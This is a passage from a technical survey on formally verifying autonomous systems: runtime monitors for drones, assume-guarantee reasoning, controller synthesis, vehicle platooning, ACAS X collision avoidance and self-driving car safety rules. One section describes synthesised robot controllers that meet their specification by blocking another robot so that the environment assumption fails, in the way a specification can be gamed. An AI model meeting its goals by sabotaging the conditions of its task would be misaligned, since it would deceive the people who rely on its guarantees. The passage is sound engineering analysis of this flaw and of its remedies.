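From any state in the safer set, no sequence of commands can take the robot out of the safe set within 2Δ. The untrusted controller therefore keeps control for a while after regaining it, and the two controllers do not alternate at every check. The programmer has to choose both Δ and the safer set. A longer Δ makes the robot more cautious, since it has to allow for more possible motion. A short Δ and a large safer set leave the untrusted controller in charge more of the time, but may lead to more switching.

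The safety theorem depends on nothing about the untrusted controller except the range of commands it can give. This matters for drones because an autopilot can fly well most of the time and still be unsafe. Desai and colleagues used the open-source PX4 autopilot to fly a drone repeatedly around four points. It followed the route most of the time but sometimes overshot at high speed, on paths that ran into obstacles. In their surveillance system, the planner, the flight controller and the battery each have their own decision module. The flight controller's module runs every 150 milliseconds and checks two intervals ahead. A drone flying at 5 m/s covers 1.5 metres in those 300 milliseconds.

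The system was tested in simulation and on a real drone, with unsafe third-party controllers and deliberately inserted errors. The case study assumes that all obstacles are stationary and known in advance, that there is no wind, and that the drone's estimate of its own state is accurate within known limits. The decision module therefore doesn't account for a crane put up after the map was made.

The theorem also assumes that every program runs on time. If the drone's computer is busy and starts the safe controller late, the drone can leave the safe set even though the decision module switched correctly. This is an assumption about the scheduler, like the one behind the Remote Agent's deadlock. A monitor on the same overloaded computer could also be late. Arithmetic is another possible source of error, because ModelPlex formulas are about exact real numbers, which a processor cannot handle.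 Platzer and his collaborators therefore built VeriPhy, a chain of proved translations from the formulas to machine code.

Developers have to design and verify the safe controller for each robot. *SOTER on ROS* (2020), which brings the framework to a widely used robot operating system, reports that much of the software can be reused across applications, but programmers have to write the task planners and protected modules separately for each one.

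### Choosing assumptions that a robot can check

So far the assumptions came from whatever the proof happened to need. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, propose choosing them with the monitor in mind. They start from the problem that nobody can list all the relevant variables of city traffic at rush hour, let alone its possible behaviours. A model that allows everything would produce so many spurious errors that verification would be useless. They therefore suggest looking for assumptions A that meet three requirements:

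- A is sufficient for the proof, so the system satisfies its specification whenever A holds.
- The system can check A cheaply while it runs.
- A is as weak as possible.

If a person supervises the system, the assumption A should also be understandable, so that the system can explain why it may fail. Seshia and colleagues expect these aims to conflict, and they accept a stronger assumption where the weakest one is too hard to check or explain.

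The conflict is sharp for the ground robot. The weakest assumption under which it can brake safely is roughly that no obstacle will reach its path before it has stopped. Sensors can't check this in advance because it concerns the next second or so. Two measurements can refute the assumption that no obstacle moves faster than V, but that assumption is stronger than necessary. A jogger running away from the robot faster than V would violate it, so a monitor would raise an alarm about someone who is no danger. Limiting the check to approaching obstacles would remove this alarm, but the robot would lose the early warning if the jogger turned round.

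Monitors check so often that even a low error rate can produce frequent false alarms. A monitor that runs ten times a second and raises a false alarm once in 10,000 checks does so about every 17 minutes. A warehouse robot that stops at each alarm loses a few seconds, but a drone that lands each time may be in more danger from the landings than from the violations the monitor is meant to detect. The drone's operators will be tempted to switch the monitor off.

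Most proofs need several assumptions, each with its own monitor, and each monitor leaves some chance that its assumption is false. If three monitors each leave a 2 percent chance, the probability that all three assumptions hold is at least 94 percent, however the errors are related, because the chance that at least one is false is no more than the sum of the three chances. With 20 such assumptions, the guaranteed probability is only 60 percent. The calculation includes only assumptions that somebody has written down.

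Some violated assumptions have no visible effect at first. *Assumption Monitoring Using Runtime Verification for UAV Temporal Task Plan Executions* (2021) studies drones whose planned series of tasks may fail "silently" when an assumption behind the plan is false. Its monitors have guarantees on their time and memory use, and the paper demonstrates them on real and simulated flights. Their alarms give operators a chance to replan, which a collision monitor seldom does.

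A robot could also carry several models and find out which one fits. Platzer describes a method that allows an action only if it passes the monitors of all the remaining models, and drops a model when its predictions fail. The robot can also choose actions that will tell the remaining models apart. On an unfamiliar floor, the models might differ in how well the brakes grip, and the robot would assume the most slippery floor until its measurements ruled that out. The safety proof requires that at least one of the models is right. If the floor were more slippery than any model allowed for, the robot could discover this only by braking and sliding farther than every model predicted.

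## A task-planning robot and a vehicle platoon: assume-guarantee reasoning

Most of the assumptions in the last two sections were about things nobody had designed, such as joggers, wind and slippery floors. An agent's environment often also contains other robots and programs, and engineers can prove properties of those. An assumption in one proof may then be the conclusion of another, and assume-guarantee reasoning combines the two proofs. This section illustrates it with a robot whose controller a computer constructs from a description of the task, and with a platoon of vehicles on a motorway.

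### The rule and its circular version

Suppose that component M₁ keeps a guarantee G whenever its surroundings keep an assumption A, and that component M₂ keeps A whatever M₁ does. Then the two components running together keep G:

A ∥ M₁ ⊨ G and M₂ ⊨ A give M₁ ∥ M₂ ⊨ G

A plays the part of the environment model E in the central form, S ∥ E ⊨ φ. That the environment stays inside the model is now something to prove about M₂. The proof about M₁ does not depend on how M₂ works, so engineers can replace M₂ with any component that keeps A. (The tool contracts in the section on language-model agents have the same form.)

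M₂ has to keep A without relying on G. Two one-line programs show what goes wrong otherwise. Both variables start at 0.

- Program 1: wait until y = 1, then set x to 1.
- Program 2: wait until x = 1, then set y to 1.

If y eventually becomes 1, so does x, and if x eventually becomes 1, so does y. Both statements are true, but together they don't prove that both variables will become 1. Neither does, because each program waits for the other forever, like the two tasks that locked up the Remote Agent.

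The same circular step is sound for the claim that neither variable is ever 1. Program 1 keeps x at 0 as long as y has been 0, and program 2 keeps y at 0 as long as x has been 0. Both variables start at 0. If both have been 0 up to step n, both are still 0 at step n + 1, so by induction they stay 0 forever. This argument depends on the starting values. If both variables started at 1, "if y is never 1, then x is never 1" would still be true because its condition fails, but the conclusion that neither variable is ever 1 would be false.

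Induction works here for safety properties, which require that something never happens, because any violation has a first moment and neither program can be the first to violate its guarantee. Liveness properties require that something eventually happens, and their violations have no first moment, so they need another argument, for example that one of the programs acts without waiting.

This mistake is easy to make. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014) make it in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, where they write that if each of two processes meets its specification in any environment that meets the other's, the two will meet both specifications when they run together. The two waiting programs are a counterexample. The error does not affect the method they are describing at that point, because the method separately requires the pair to meet both specifications.

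### From a task to a controller

In the earlier cases, people wrote an agent and then tried to verify it. Kress-Gazit, Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Temporal-Logic-Based Reactive Mission and Motion Planning*, start from the task and let an algorithm construct the controller, an approach known as synthesis. The user writes a formula of the form

φₑ ⇒ φₛ

where φₑ describes how the environment may behave and φₛ what the robot must do. Each half has three parts: how things start, how they may change from one step to the next, and which goals must come true again and again.

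One of their tasks takes place in a building with 12 regions. The robot looks for Nemo in regions 1, 3, 5 and 8. If it finds him, it stays where it is and turns on its camera. If he disappears, it turns the camera off and resumes the search. The environment has one variable, *seen*, which is true when the sensor detects Nemo. Its half of the formula contains two assumptions:

- At the start, *seen* is false.
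- While the robot is outside regions 1, 3, 5 and 8, *seen* does not change. In symbols, with rᵢ for "the robot is in region i" and ○ for "at the next step", this is □((¬r₁ ∧ ¬r₃ ∧ ¬r₅ ∧ ¬r₈) ⇒ (○seen ⇔ seen)).

Nemo has no goals, so he may turn up once, often or never. The robot's half is longer:

- It starts in region 1, 2 or 3 with the camera off.
- It moves only between adjoining regions. From region 1, for instance, it can go to region 9 or stay.
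- If *seen* is true at the next step, the robot stays in its region and the camera is on. Otherwise the camera is off.
- □◇(r₁ ∨ seen), and the same for regions 3, 5 and 8. The robot keeps returning to each of these regions unless it keeps seeing Nemo.

The algorithm treats the formula as a game. At each step the environment sets the value of *seen* within its rules, then the robot moves within its own. The algorithm looks for a strategy that meets the robot's goals whatever the environment does. This can take doubly exponential time for arbitrary temporal formulas, but for formulas of this restricted shape, known as GR(1), the time grows with the cube of the number of states.

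The strategy is a finite automaton in which each state specifies a region and whether the camera is on. Simple motion controllers carry it out, each driving the robot from any point in one region into the next. In a published run, the robot starts in region 3, finds Nemo in region 5 and turns on the camera. When Nemo disappears, the robot resumes searching. Kress-Gazit and colleagues could generate an automaton with 50,000 states in about an hour on an ordinary desktop, and one with a few hundred states in a few seconds. The number of states can grow exponentially with the number of sensors and actions.

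The algorithm produces no controller if the task is impossible, which can expose mistakes in the requirements. In a larger example, a robot herds dogs, cats and mice through 35 regions. The original rules required it to start herding any dog it saw, and any cat it saw unless it was already herding a mouse, but it could not herd a dog and a cat together. The robot could not obey all these rules if a dog and a cat appeared at once, so the algorithm produced no controller until someone changed the rule about cats.

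If the environment violates the assumptions made about it while the robot runs, the automaton usually has no move left and the robot stops. This happens if the sensor reports Nemo in region 9, or if somebody carries the robot to another region. Kress-Gazit and colleagues assume perfect sensors, so a single false detection in the wrong place can end the mission. But after a missed detection, the robot drives past Nemo and keeps searching, as the formula requires when *seen* is false.

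They also use two robots, in an example where the proofs do not depend on each other in a circle. Robot 1 searches as before and sends a message naming the region where it has found Nemo. Robot 2 waits, joins it there and turns on a light. Robot 2's formula assumes that it never receives messages naming two regions at once. Robot 1's formula ensures this, because each message depends on the region Robot 1 is in, and it can be in only one at a time. Robot 1 relies on nothing from Robot 2, so the only assumptions left are about Nemo, the sensors and the radio. There is a small gap at the first step, where Robot 2 assumes that no message arrives but Robot 1's published formula does not require it to be silent. An engineer would have to add that requirement.

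### Winning by breaking the assumption

The formula φₑ ⇒ φₛ is also true when φₑ is false. Kress-Gazit and colleagues point out that the robot therefore wins the game if the environment fails to reach its goals, even if the robot caused the failure. The robot can't win this way in their example because Nemo has no goals. Bloem and colleagues compare the problem to a football coach who promises to win a match if none of his players gets injured, and who can keep the promise by injuring one of them.

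*Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) gives an example with two robots in a maze of three columns and two rows. Walls separate the upper and lower cells in the left and right columns, so the robots can move between rows only in the middle column. Our robot has to keep visiting the upper left and lower right corners. The formula includes the assumption that the other robot, which moves first in each round, keeps visiting the lower left and upper right corners. Without an assumption like this, the task would be impossible, because the other robot could stay in the middle column forever.

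A sensible strategy is to wait until the other robot has passed through the middle and then cross, but the synthesis tool slugs found a different one. Once the other robot has moved to the upper row, ours drives to the lower left corner and stays there. The other robot can never visit that corner again, so the assumption is false and the formula is true. If the other robot doesn't start moving at once, ours parks in the passage instead. In both cases, our robot never visits its own goal in the upper left again.

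The strategy satisfies the formula, so a model checker would accept it. But the other premise of the assume-guarantee rule fails, because the other robot cannot satisfy the assumption no matter what ours does. We therefore cannot use the rule to conclude anything about the two robots together.

A stricter reading of the implication partly fixes this. In GR(1) synthesis, the system must keep its safety guarantees at least as long as the environment keeps its safety assumptions. Bloem and colleagues test this on a system that must grant every request in the next step, in an environment assumed to make infinitely many requests but never to repeat one before it has been granted. A system that grants nothing blocks all further requests and so falsifies the assumption. The strict reading rules this out, because the system breaks its own safety guarantee first. But if the system only has to grant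 each request *eventually*, it can still satisfy the specification by granting nothing, since there is no step at which it violates that guarantee.

### What the remedies give up

A more radical solution is to accept only assumptions that the environment can satisfy whatever the agent does. *Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions* (2018) makes this part of the definition of an environment assumption. The maze assumption does not meet this requirement, because our robot can always block the passage. The requirement removes the flaw but also rules out many natural assumptions about things a robot can obstruct. Checking whether a formula meets it can take doubly exponential time.

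Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008), in *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, compute assumptions that pass this test. They start from a task that no controller can fulfil and look for a condition on the environment that makes it possible. In their example, a system must grant every request at some later step, but may not grant anything in the step after a grant or a "cancel" signal. If the environment cancels at every step, the system can never grant anything. Several assumptions would help:

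- The environment never cancels. A controller built on this assumption can simply ignore the signal.
- The environment stops cancelling infinitely often. This restricts it even when nobody has requested anything.
- After every request, there is a later step without a "cancel". This asks for less, and it could be weakened further by dropping the demand once the system has granted the request.

Their algorithm works directly on the game, first removing as few of the environment's moves as possible. It then declares some of the remaining moves fair, meaning that if the environment can make such a move infinitely often, it must do so infinitely often. A robot gains nothing by blocking a fair move, because an environment that cannot make the move does not violate the assumption, and the robot must still reach its goals.

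Chatterjee and colleagues give up on finding the weakest assumption, because sometimes there is no single weakest one, and because finding a smallest set of fair moves is NP-hard, so no fast method is known in general. They settle for a set from which no move can be dropped. They derive the assumption from the task alone, so it describes an environment in which the task is possible, and someone still has to check whether the robot's actual surroundings fit that description.

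Bloem and colleagues review about a dozen approaches against four goals. A system should meet its guarantees when the assumptions hold, do as well as it can when they don't, keep trying when success isn't certain, and help the environment satisfy the assumptions. The plain implication from assumptions to guarantees achieves only the first goal. For example, an air-traffic system might assume fewer than 100 planes at a time. If that assumption fails, a synthesised system may stop serving any planes, because the implication is then already true.

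None of the reviewed approaches meets all four goals. Robust synthesis limits the damage after a violation, but it plans for the worst case, so the system may achieve less than it could in a more favorable environment. Handing control to a human operator helps only if one is available and has enough warning to act. Designing both partners together makes them cooperate, but each may then work only with the other.

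Majumdar and colleagues keep the formula and also require the controller to always leave the environment a way to reach its goals. They call such a strategy non-conflicting. In the maze, their algorithm finds the sensible strategy, in which both robots keep crossing.

The condition is about what the environment could still do, so no single run can settle whether a controller meets it. If the other robot never reaches its corner, it may have been blocked or it may have chosen to stay away. A runtime monitor that records only events couldn't tell the difference. The algorithm has to examine the whole game, which in theory grows no faster than the usual method but in practice costs more:

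| Maze (columns × rows) | Usual algorithm | Non-conflicting algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 2 | 10 states, under 1 s | 46 states, under 1 s |
| 3 × 10 | 34 states, under 1 s | 1,401 states, 8 s |
| 3 × 20 | 64 states, 21 s | 5,799 states, 201 s |
| 63 × 2 | 397 states, under 1 s | 14,259 states, 32 s |

In all four mazes, the usual algorithm produced a strategy that parks our robot where it blocks the other one, which takes few states. Majumdar and colleagues then let the other robot move two cells at a time and jump over ours, which made blocking impossible. In the 3 × 20 maze, the usual algorithm now needed 3,926 states and 37 seconds, against 6,000 states and 163 seconds for theirs. Most of the original difference in size in that maze therefore arose because their strategy did the task while the usual one avoided it. In the 63 × 2 maze, this explains only about a third of the difference,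 since the usual algorithm now needed 4,938 states and theirs 15,465.

The non-conflicting controller must leave the other robot a route to its goals, but the other robot may not be able to take that route. Suppose the other robot has reached the upper row and must return to the lower left to recharge before it can visit the upper right. Our robot is waiting in the passage for the other to reach the upper right. Each waits for the other, as the two one-line programs do. The formula left out the battery, so the algorithm treated a route as open even though the real robot could not use it.

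### A platoon verified in two halves

The platoon of Kamali, Dennis and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning*, also joins proofs about separate parts, but here people wrote the agents by hand. A professional driver drives the lead vehicle, and the others follow it automatically with gaps of about 5 metres. Suppose a vehicle wants to join in the middle, in front of vehicle X:

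1. It sends a request to the leader.
2. The leader tells X to increase its gap to about 17 metres. When X has done so, the leader sends its agreement.
3. The driver of the joining vehicle changes lane by hand.
4. The automatic speed control takes over and closes up to the vehicle in front. Within 20 metres, the automatic steering starts too.
5. The joining vehicle reports to the leader, which tells X to return to the normal gap.

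An agent program in each vehicle makes these decisions. Kamali and colleagues wanted to verify the program that actually runs, so they used Agent Java PathFinder, which had also been used to check the cruise-control agent. It is slow and cannot handle clocks, so checking the whole platoon with it was infeasible and they split the problem.

They checked the agent program by itself, with a stand-in that supplies every combination of percepts and messages. The stand-in has no clock: where the real radio delivers a message within three seconds, say, the model only says that it arrives eventually. This includes every real delay and many impossible ones, so it is an over-approximation. They proved, among other things, that:

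- a vehicle that never believes it has the leader's agreement never starts to change lane;
- a vehicle that never believes it is close enough to the one in front never switches on the automatic steering;
- a vehicle that has asked to join, is not yet in the right lane and eventually receives the agreement will eventually start to change lane.

The check took around 12 hours.

They checked the timing with Uppaal, a model checker for automata that have clocks. Their Uppaal model has a leader and three other vehicles, and replaces each agent program with a simple automaton that sends and receives the same messages. In the model, a lane change takes 15 to 25 seconds, and adjusting a gap and closing up take 5 to 15 seconds each. They proved that whenever a vehicle has received the agreement, the vehicle behind the gap has already made room. They also proved that joining takes between 50 and 90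 seconds and leaving takes between 30 and 50. These checks took less than 3 seconds. Kamali and colleagues report no state counts for either model.

The bounds are a little puzzling, since the listed durations add up to only 30 to 70 seconds for joining and 20 to 40 for leaving. The timing model presumably contains delays that the description omits.

Neither half alone shows that a vehicle changes lane only into a gap that X has opened. The agent proof says that there is no lane change without agreement, and the timing proof that there is no agreement without a gap. Joining them takes a theorem, which relies on three assumptions:

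- The clockless stand-in really does include everything that the timed vehicles and radio can do.
- Each property concerns either one agent's beliefs or the platoon's timing. A requirement such as "the vehicle believes within five seconds that it may join" mixes the two, and the theorem does not cover it.
- The simple automaton behaves towards the outside exactly as the agent program does, and the program's own computing takes no time.

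The reasoning isn't circular, because the stand-in assumes nothing about what the other agents guarantee. The third assumption is the weakest, because Kamali and colleagues built the automata by hand. They extracted formulas describing the automata's behaviour and verified that the agent program satisfies them. The program and the automata therefore agree on those formulas, but may differ in other ways. The researchers planned to generate the automata from the program automatically.

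### What the platoon leaves to the road

Both models represent a gap only as a message that a vehicle has made room, with no positions or speeds. Whether X actually keeps 17 metres depends on its speed control, which Kamali and colleagues leave to control engineers. *Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and Time* (2018) adds space to decisions and time. The timing model also assumes that vehicles always adjust their gaps and close up within the stated times, which come from an engineering study. A heavy lorry on a wet downhill stretch might need longer.

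The driver's behavior is harder to predict. The model allows for a driver who fails to change lanes in time, in which case the leader tells X to close the gap again. A real driver might hesitate behind a slow car and move into the gap just as it is closing. The proof still holds, but it shows only that there was room when the agreement arrived. Whether there is still room when the driver changes lanes depends on the driver and on X's sensors.

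The timing proofs also cover only four vehicles, with a leader that handles one request at a time, so they do not extend to longer platoons.

The most serious omission is the handling of late messages. If the radio slows down for a while, the platoon should adjust to stay safe, and if the delays persist, it should dissolve. Kamali and colleagues left both procedures out of the verified program. The procedures would probably make the platoon safer on a motorway, but adding them increased the number of states so much that the checker could no longer verify any property.

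## ACAS X: pilots as part of the environment

Unlike the vehicles in a platoon, which steer themselves for most of the journey, an airborne collision-avoidance system can only advise a pilot, so every proof about it depends on how the pilot responds. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation in the United States, began developing the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) in the 1970s after a series of mid-air collisions. The FAA designed ACAS X, the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System, as the successor to TCAS.

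ACAS X tracks nearby aircraft and tells the pilot to climb, to descend, or to avoid doing one of these. It never advises a turn. It is meant to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. These distances define a flat cylinder around the aircraft, which researchers call the puck. The aircraft receiving the advice is the ownship, and the other is the intruder.

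### A table too large to check directly

ACAS X chooses its advisories using a precomputed table of scores. The designers calculated the scores from a Markov decision process, a model that gives the probability of each possible next state after each action. The model subtracts many points for a near collision and a few for an advisory, because frequent warnings distract pilots. In flight, the system interpolates between table entries and issues the advisory with the highest expected score. For a single intruder, it has 16 advisories, ranging from "do not climb at more than 2,000 feet per minute" to "climb at 2,500 or more", as well as "clear of conflict", which requires no action.

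The table therefore gives the best advice on average in the designers' model, but that advice may not always be safe. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, wanted a check that did not rely on that model. Directly proving the table safe was infeasible because it defines 29,212,664 interpolation regions in a five-dimensional space. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, put the number of cases at half a trillion or more.

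Jeannin and colleagues worked in the other direction:

1. For each advisory, they defined a safe region, a set of positions and speeds from which a pilot who follows the advisory cannot have a near collision.
2. They proved this with a hybrid system, the kind of model used for the ground robot, in the theorem prover KeYmaera X.
3. They looked up the table's advice in each stored state and checked whether the state was in that advisory's safe region.

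The proofs in the second step do not mention the table, so the FAA can change the table without invalidating them.

### When "climb" is safe

For example, an advisory may require a climb of at least 1,500 feet per minute (25 feet per second). The pilot should accelerate upwards at g/4 (about 8 ft/s²) or more until the aircraft reaches that rate. The slowest climb that complies gives the ownship's lowest compliant path. An intruder is therefore safe if it is more than 100 feet below this path whenever the two aircraft are within 500 feet of each other horizontally.

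Let r be the horizontal distance in feet, r_v the closing speed, v the ownship's initial climb rate, v_lo the advised rate and a_lo the minimum acceleration. In a head-on encounter, the intruder comes within 500 feet after t = (r − 500)/r_v seconds. If the ownship has reached the advised rate by then, it has gained at least v_lo·t − (v_lo − v)²/2a_lo. The second term is the height it loses by not climbing at the full rate from the start. An ownship that was not descending at the start keeps gaining height, so the tightest moment is t. The intruder's initial height h above the ownship must satisfy

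h < v_lo·t − (v_lo − v)²/2a_lo − 100

Suppose both aircraft are flying level, 16,500 feet apart, and closing at 800 feet per second (about 470 knots). Then t is 20 seconds, and the limit is 500 − 39 − 100, or about 361 feet. An intruder 300 feet above the ownship is in the safe region. The ownship must climb through the intruder's altitude, but it will be at least 161 feet above the intruder when they meet. An intruder 400 feet above is outside the region because the margin could be only 61 feet. An intruder 3,000 feet above is also outside it, because the advisory sets no upper limit on how fast the pilot climbs.

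A pilot also needs time to react. The specification allows 5 seconds, and Jeannin and colleagues let the pilot accelerate in either direction during this delay, up to a limit that is usually g/2. In the example, the result depends heavily on what the pilot does in those seconds:

| First 5 seconds | Highest safe position of the intruder |
|---|---|
| Pilot complies at once | 361 ft above the ownship |
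| Pilot keeps flying level | 236 ft above |
| Pilot accelerates downwards at g/2 | 618 ft below |

A pilot who flies level for 5 seconds instead of climbing at 25 feet per second ends up 125 feet lower. In the last row, the ownship is descending at about 4,800 feet per minute when the pilot starts to comply, and needs another 13 seconds to reach the advised climb rate. Jeannin and colleagues concede that such a pilot may be unrealistic.

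### What the proof assumes of people

The theorem allows any number of advisories in a row, as long as each is safe when the system issues it. It also allows any compliant way of flying. Apart from that, Jeannin and colleagues assume that:

- the pilot follows every advisory, starting within 5 seconds, or 3 seconds if the system is strengthening an earlier one;
- she accelerates at g/4 or more, or g/3 for a strengthened advisory, until she reaches the advised rate;
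- the intruder keeps a constant vertical speed;
- neither aircraft turns or changes its horizontal speed.

Encounters that are not head-on need no extra assumption. For example, if the intruder's path passes 300 feet to one side of the ownship, it is equivalent to a head-on encounter with a puck of radius √(500² − 300²) = 400 feet.

The first two assumptions come from the ACAS X design. The third is the least realistic, because an intruder with its own collision-avoidance system may also receive an advisory, and the assumption fails if its pilot obeys. Jeannin and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions about both aircraft's paths weaken the guarantee.

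### From a proof to a quick check

The definition of the safe region refers to every moment of the encounter, and a computer cannot test infinitely many moments one by one. Jeannin and colleagues therefore worked out by hand an equivalent set of inequalities that refer only to the current state, including the formula above. General algorithms for such conversions were too slow for formulas with this many variables.

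In *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners*, Kheterpal, Tang and Jeannin (2022) automated the conversion for shapes that move in a plane without rotating. In the example, the lower front corner of the puck determines the limit because the intruder meets that corner first. While the ownship descends, the lower rear corner can determine it instead. Their method finds the pair of corners that bounds the danger zone on each stretch of the path. It also checks the whole shape at each point where the pair changes, because the corners' paths alone would miss a small notch there. They proved that the resulting formula misses no collisions and reports no false ones.

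Somebody then has to prove the whole system safe again with the new formula. For ACAS X this took more than 200 proof commands, because the two formulas are equivalent only under certain conditions, such as positive values for the constants. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (Prebet and Platzer, 2026) reduces this to 16 commands. Its method requires a proof that the conditions hold where the formula changes, and transfers the rest of the safety proof automatically. The shorter proof matters because engineers revise such systems repeatedly and must recheck them each time. Neither advance affects the assumptions about pilots.

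### Where the table left the safe region

Jeannin and colleagues checked version 13 of the table in all 648 billion states for which it stores scores. The check took ten computers about eight days. They counted a state as a counterexample if the table's advisory failed the safety condition and another available advisory met it.

Their first condition required each advisory to be safe even if the pilot followed it forever. They tested it in the roughly 196 billion states with no previous advisory and found about 15 billion counterexamples. The ACAS X designers regarded many of these as false alarms because the system deliberately starts with a mild advisory when there is still time and strengthens it later if needed. In tests, the full system resolved many of these encounters this way.

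Jeannin and colleagues therefore defined a weaker condition, calling an advisory "safeable" if it is safe or if later advisories can still make it safe. This left between 32 million and 899 million counterexamples, depending on the assumptions about the pilot, or at most 0.14 percent of the states. With a 5-second delay, the count was lowest for a pilot who keeps an almost constant vertical speed while waiting and highest for one who may accelerate up or down at up to g/2.

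A lower count of counterexamples doesn't necessarily mean a safer system. For the steadiest pilot, the count fell from 266 million with an immediate response to 32 million with the 5-second delay. Jeannin and colleagues suggest this is because a slower pilot leaves more states in which no advisory works, and those states aren't counted. There were between 11 and 14 billion such states.

In one counterexample to the first condition, the ownship is climbing at 1,980 feet per minute, and an intruder 600 feet above it is descending at 1,500. They are 4,000 feet apart horizontally and closing at 200 feet per second. If neither changes course, the ownship is already about 415 feet above the intruder when they come within 500 feet horizontally. The table's advice is "do not climb". If the pilot levels off at g/4, the intruder is only about 95 feet above the ownship at that moment and still descending,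 which is a near collision unless a later advisory prevents it. The ACAS X team had independently found the same behavior in simulations and was correcting it.

In a safeable counterexample, the ownship is descending at 2,000 feet per minute and the intruder, 300 feet above it, at 3,000. The table's advice is to maintain the descent. Even the strongest later advisory to descend requires only 2,500 feet per minute, so the vertical gap keeps shrinking, and the two aircraft are within horizontal range of each other for 7 seconds. "Do not descend" or "climb" would have been safeable.

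Jeannin and colleagues do not claim that every counterexample is dangerous, because their conditions are sufficient for safety but not always necessary, and real aircraft often level off where the model has them continue straight. They turned counterexamples into test encounters for the designers, which seems the right use for them. They call the comparison a test of the table, not a verification, because it assumes perfect sensors and covers only the stored states, while in flight the system mostly interpolates between those states.

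### An intruder that makes its own decisions

Cleaveland and colleagues drop the assumption that the intruder flies straight. They model the encounter as a hybrid game, a hybrid system in which two players make independent choices. The ownship's pilot has a winning strategy if she can avoid a near collision whatever the intruder does within its limits. The game also applies when both pilots want to avoid a collision, because they can still choose maneuvers that conflict.

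In the version with vertical maneuvers, the system may issue any advisory that is safe in the current state. The pilot then chooses an acceleration without knowing the intruder's. The intruder can accelerate up or down at any rate up to a limit c, and may change its acceleration any number of times before the pilot chooses again. The model orders the choices this way because ACAS X tracks other aircraft's positions and velocities but not their accelerations.

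The winning strategy for a climb is to accelerate at a_lo + c until the ownship is climbing at the advised rate relative to the intruder, then continue accelerating at c. Even if the intruder accelerates upwards at its maximum, c, the ownship gains height on it as fast as it would on an intruder flying straight. The safe region for an intruder flying straight therefore remains valid when speeds are measured relative to the intruder. The theorem does not cover intruders so agile that the ownship cannot accelerate at a_lo + c.

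Another version lets the intruder vary the closing speed, so an advisory has to be safe at every speed up to a maximum. In the earlier example, a maximum of 1,000 feet per second would let the intruder arrive after 16 seconds instead of 20, lowering the limit from 361 feet to 261.

The game makes the proof stronger about the intruder but weaker about the ownship's pilot. The 2016 theorem covers every pilot who complies with the advisory, while the game theorem shows only that the pilot has a strategy for avoiding a near collision. Suppose c is g/8 and an intruder that was flying level accelerates upwards for 20 seconds. A pilot who follows the strategy is then climbing at about 6,300 feet per minute, although the advisory was for 1,500. The model limits her acceleration but not her climb rate, and nothing on her display indicates that she should climb that fast.

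The game models also leave out the reaction delay, so the pilot responds to each advisory immediately. The intruder cannot turn around, and no version lets it maneuver both vertically and horizontally. Cleaveland and colleagues extended the proof to follow-up advisories for vertical maneuvers only and did not repeat the comparison with the table.

### The collision over Überlingen

On 1 July 2002 a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo jet collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both aircraft carried TCAS, the older system, so the accident is not evidence about ACAS X. TCAS advised the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. An air traffic controller had told the Tupolev's crew to descend, and they followed him while the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended.

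Jeannin and colleagues describe an earlier analysis of TCAS in which Lygeros and Lynch assumed that the system eventually advises one aircraft to climb and the other to descend. Lygeros and Lynch derived a minimum vertical separation from this assumption. The advisories over Überlingen were opposite, but the aircraft collided because one crew did not follow theirs.

The Tupolev's crew broke the first assumption listed above. The 2016 model allows a pilot to fly the wrong way for 5 seconds, but only if the pilot complies afterwards. The Boeing's crew did comply, but the intruder, the Tupolev, changed its vertical speed, which the 2016 model also rules out. The hybrid game allows such changes within the limit c, and it doesn't need to model the controller because the intruder's reasons for descending make no difference. However, the theorem would have applied to the Boeing only if its crew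 had descended faster than the Tupolev by the margin the strategy requires, and the rate TCAS advised would not have been enough.

A modeller could also allow the ownship's pilot to ignore every advisory. The advisories would then no longer restrict how the aircraft moves, so the proof could not show whether one is better than another. Any useful theorem about ACAS X therefore has to assume some compliance. Training, and a clear rule about whether to obey the system or the controller, can make that assumption true more often.

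## Self-driving cars: written assumptions about other road users

The proofs about ACAS X assume that trained pilots follow an advisory within seconds, but a self-driving car shares the road with people whose only instructions are the traffic rules, which they often break. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposes writing down what a car may assume about other road users, so that regulators can debate the numerical values. It calls the result Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS).

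Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua wanted a model because test driving cannot supply the evidence. They estimate that human drivers cause about one death per million hours, and they expect society to demand that machines be a thousand times safer. A car twice as dangerous as that target would still have a 14 percent chance of driving a billion hours, or about 30 billion miles, without killing anyone. Every change to the software would also require new miles. Simulation runs into Smith's problem, since somebody has to show that the simulator matches the road. A simulator that is accurate for one driving program may also be wrong for the next, which might confuse nearby human drivers by behaving oddly.

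### A reasonable worst case

A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway can't stop other cars from swerving into it, so no car driving in traffic can be guaranteed to avoid every accident. RSS instead offers a guarantee that the car will never cause one, much as passive safety divides responsibility for collisions between the ground robot and its obstacles.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues take the standard from tort law, where the duty of care requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. Drivers who prepared for the extreme worst case could not drive at all, so they prepare for a reasonable one. They expect the car in front to brake hard, for example, but not to reverse at them. RSS turns this into mathematics through five rules:

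- Do not hit someone from behind.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Treat right of way as something others give you, not something you take.
- Be careful where you cannot see far.
- If you can avoid an accident without causing another, do so.

### The following distance

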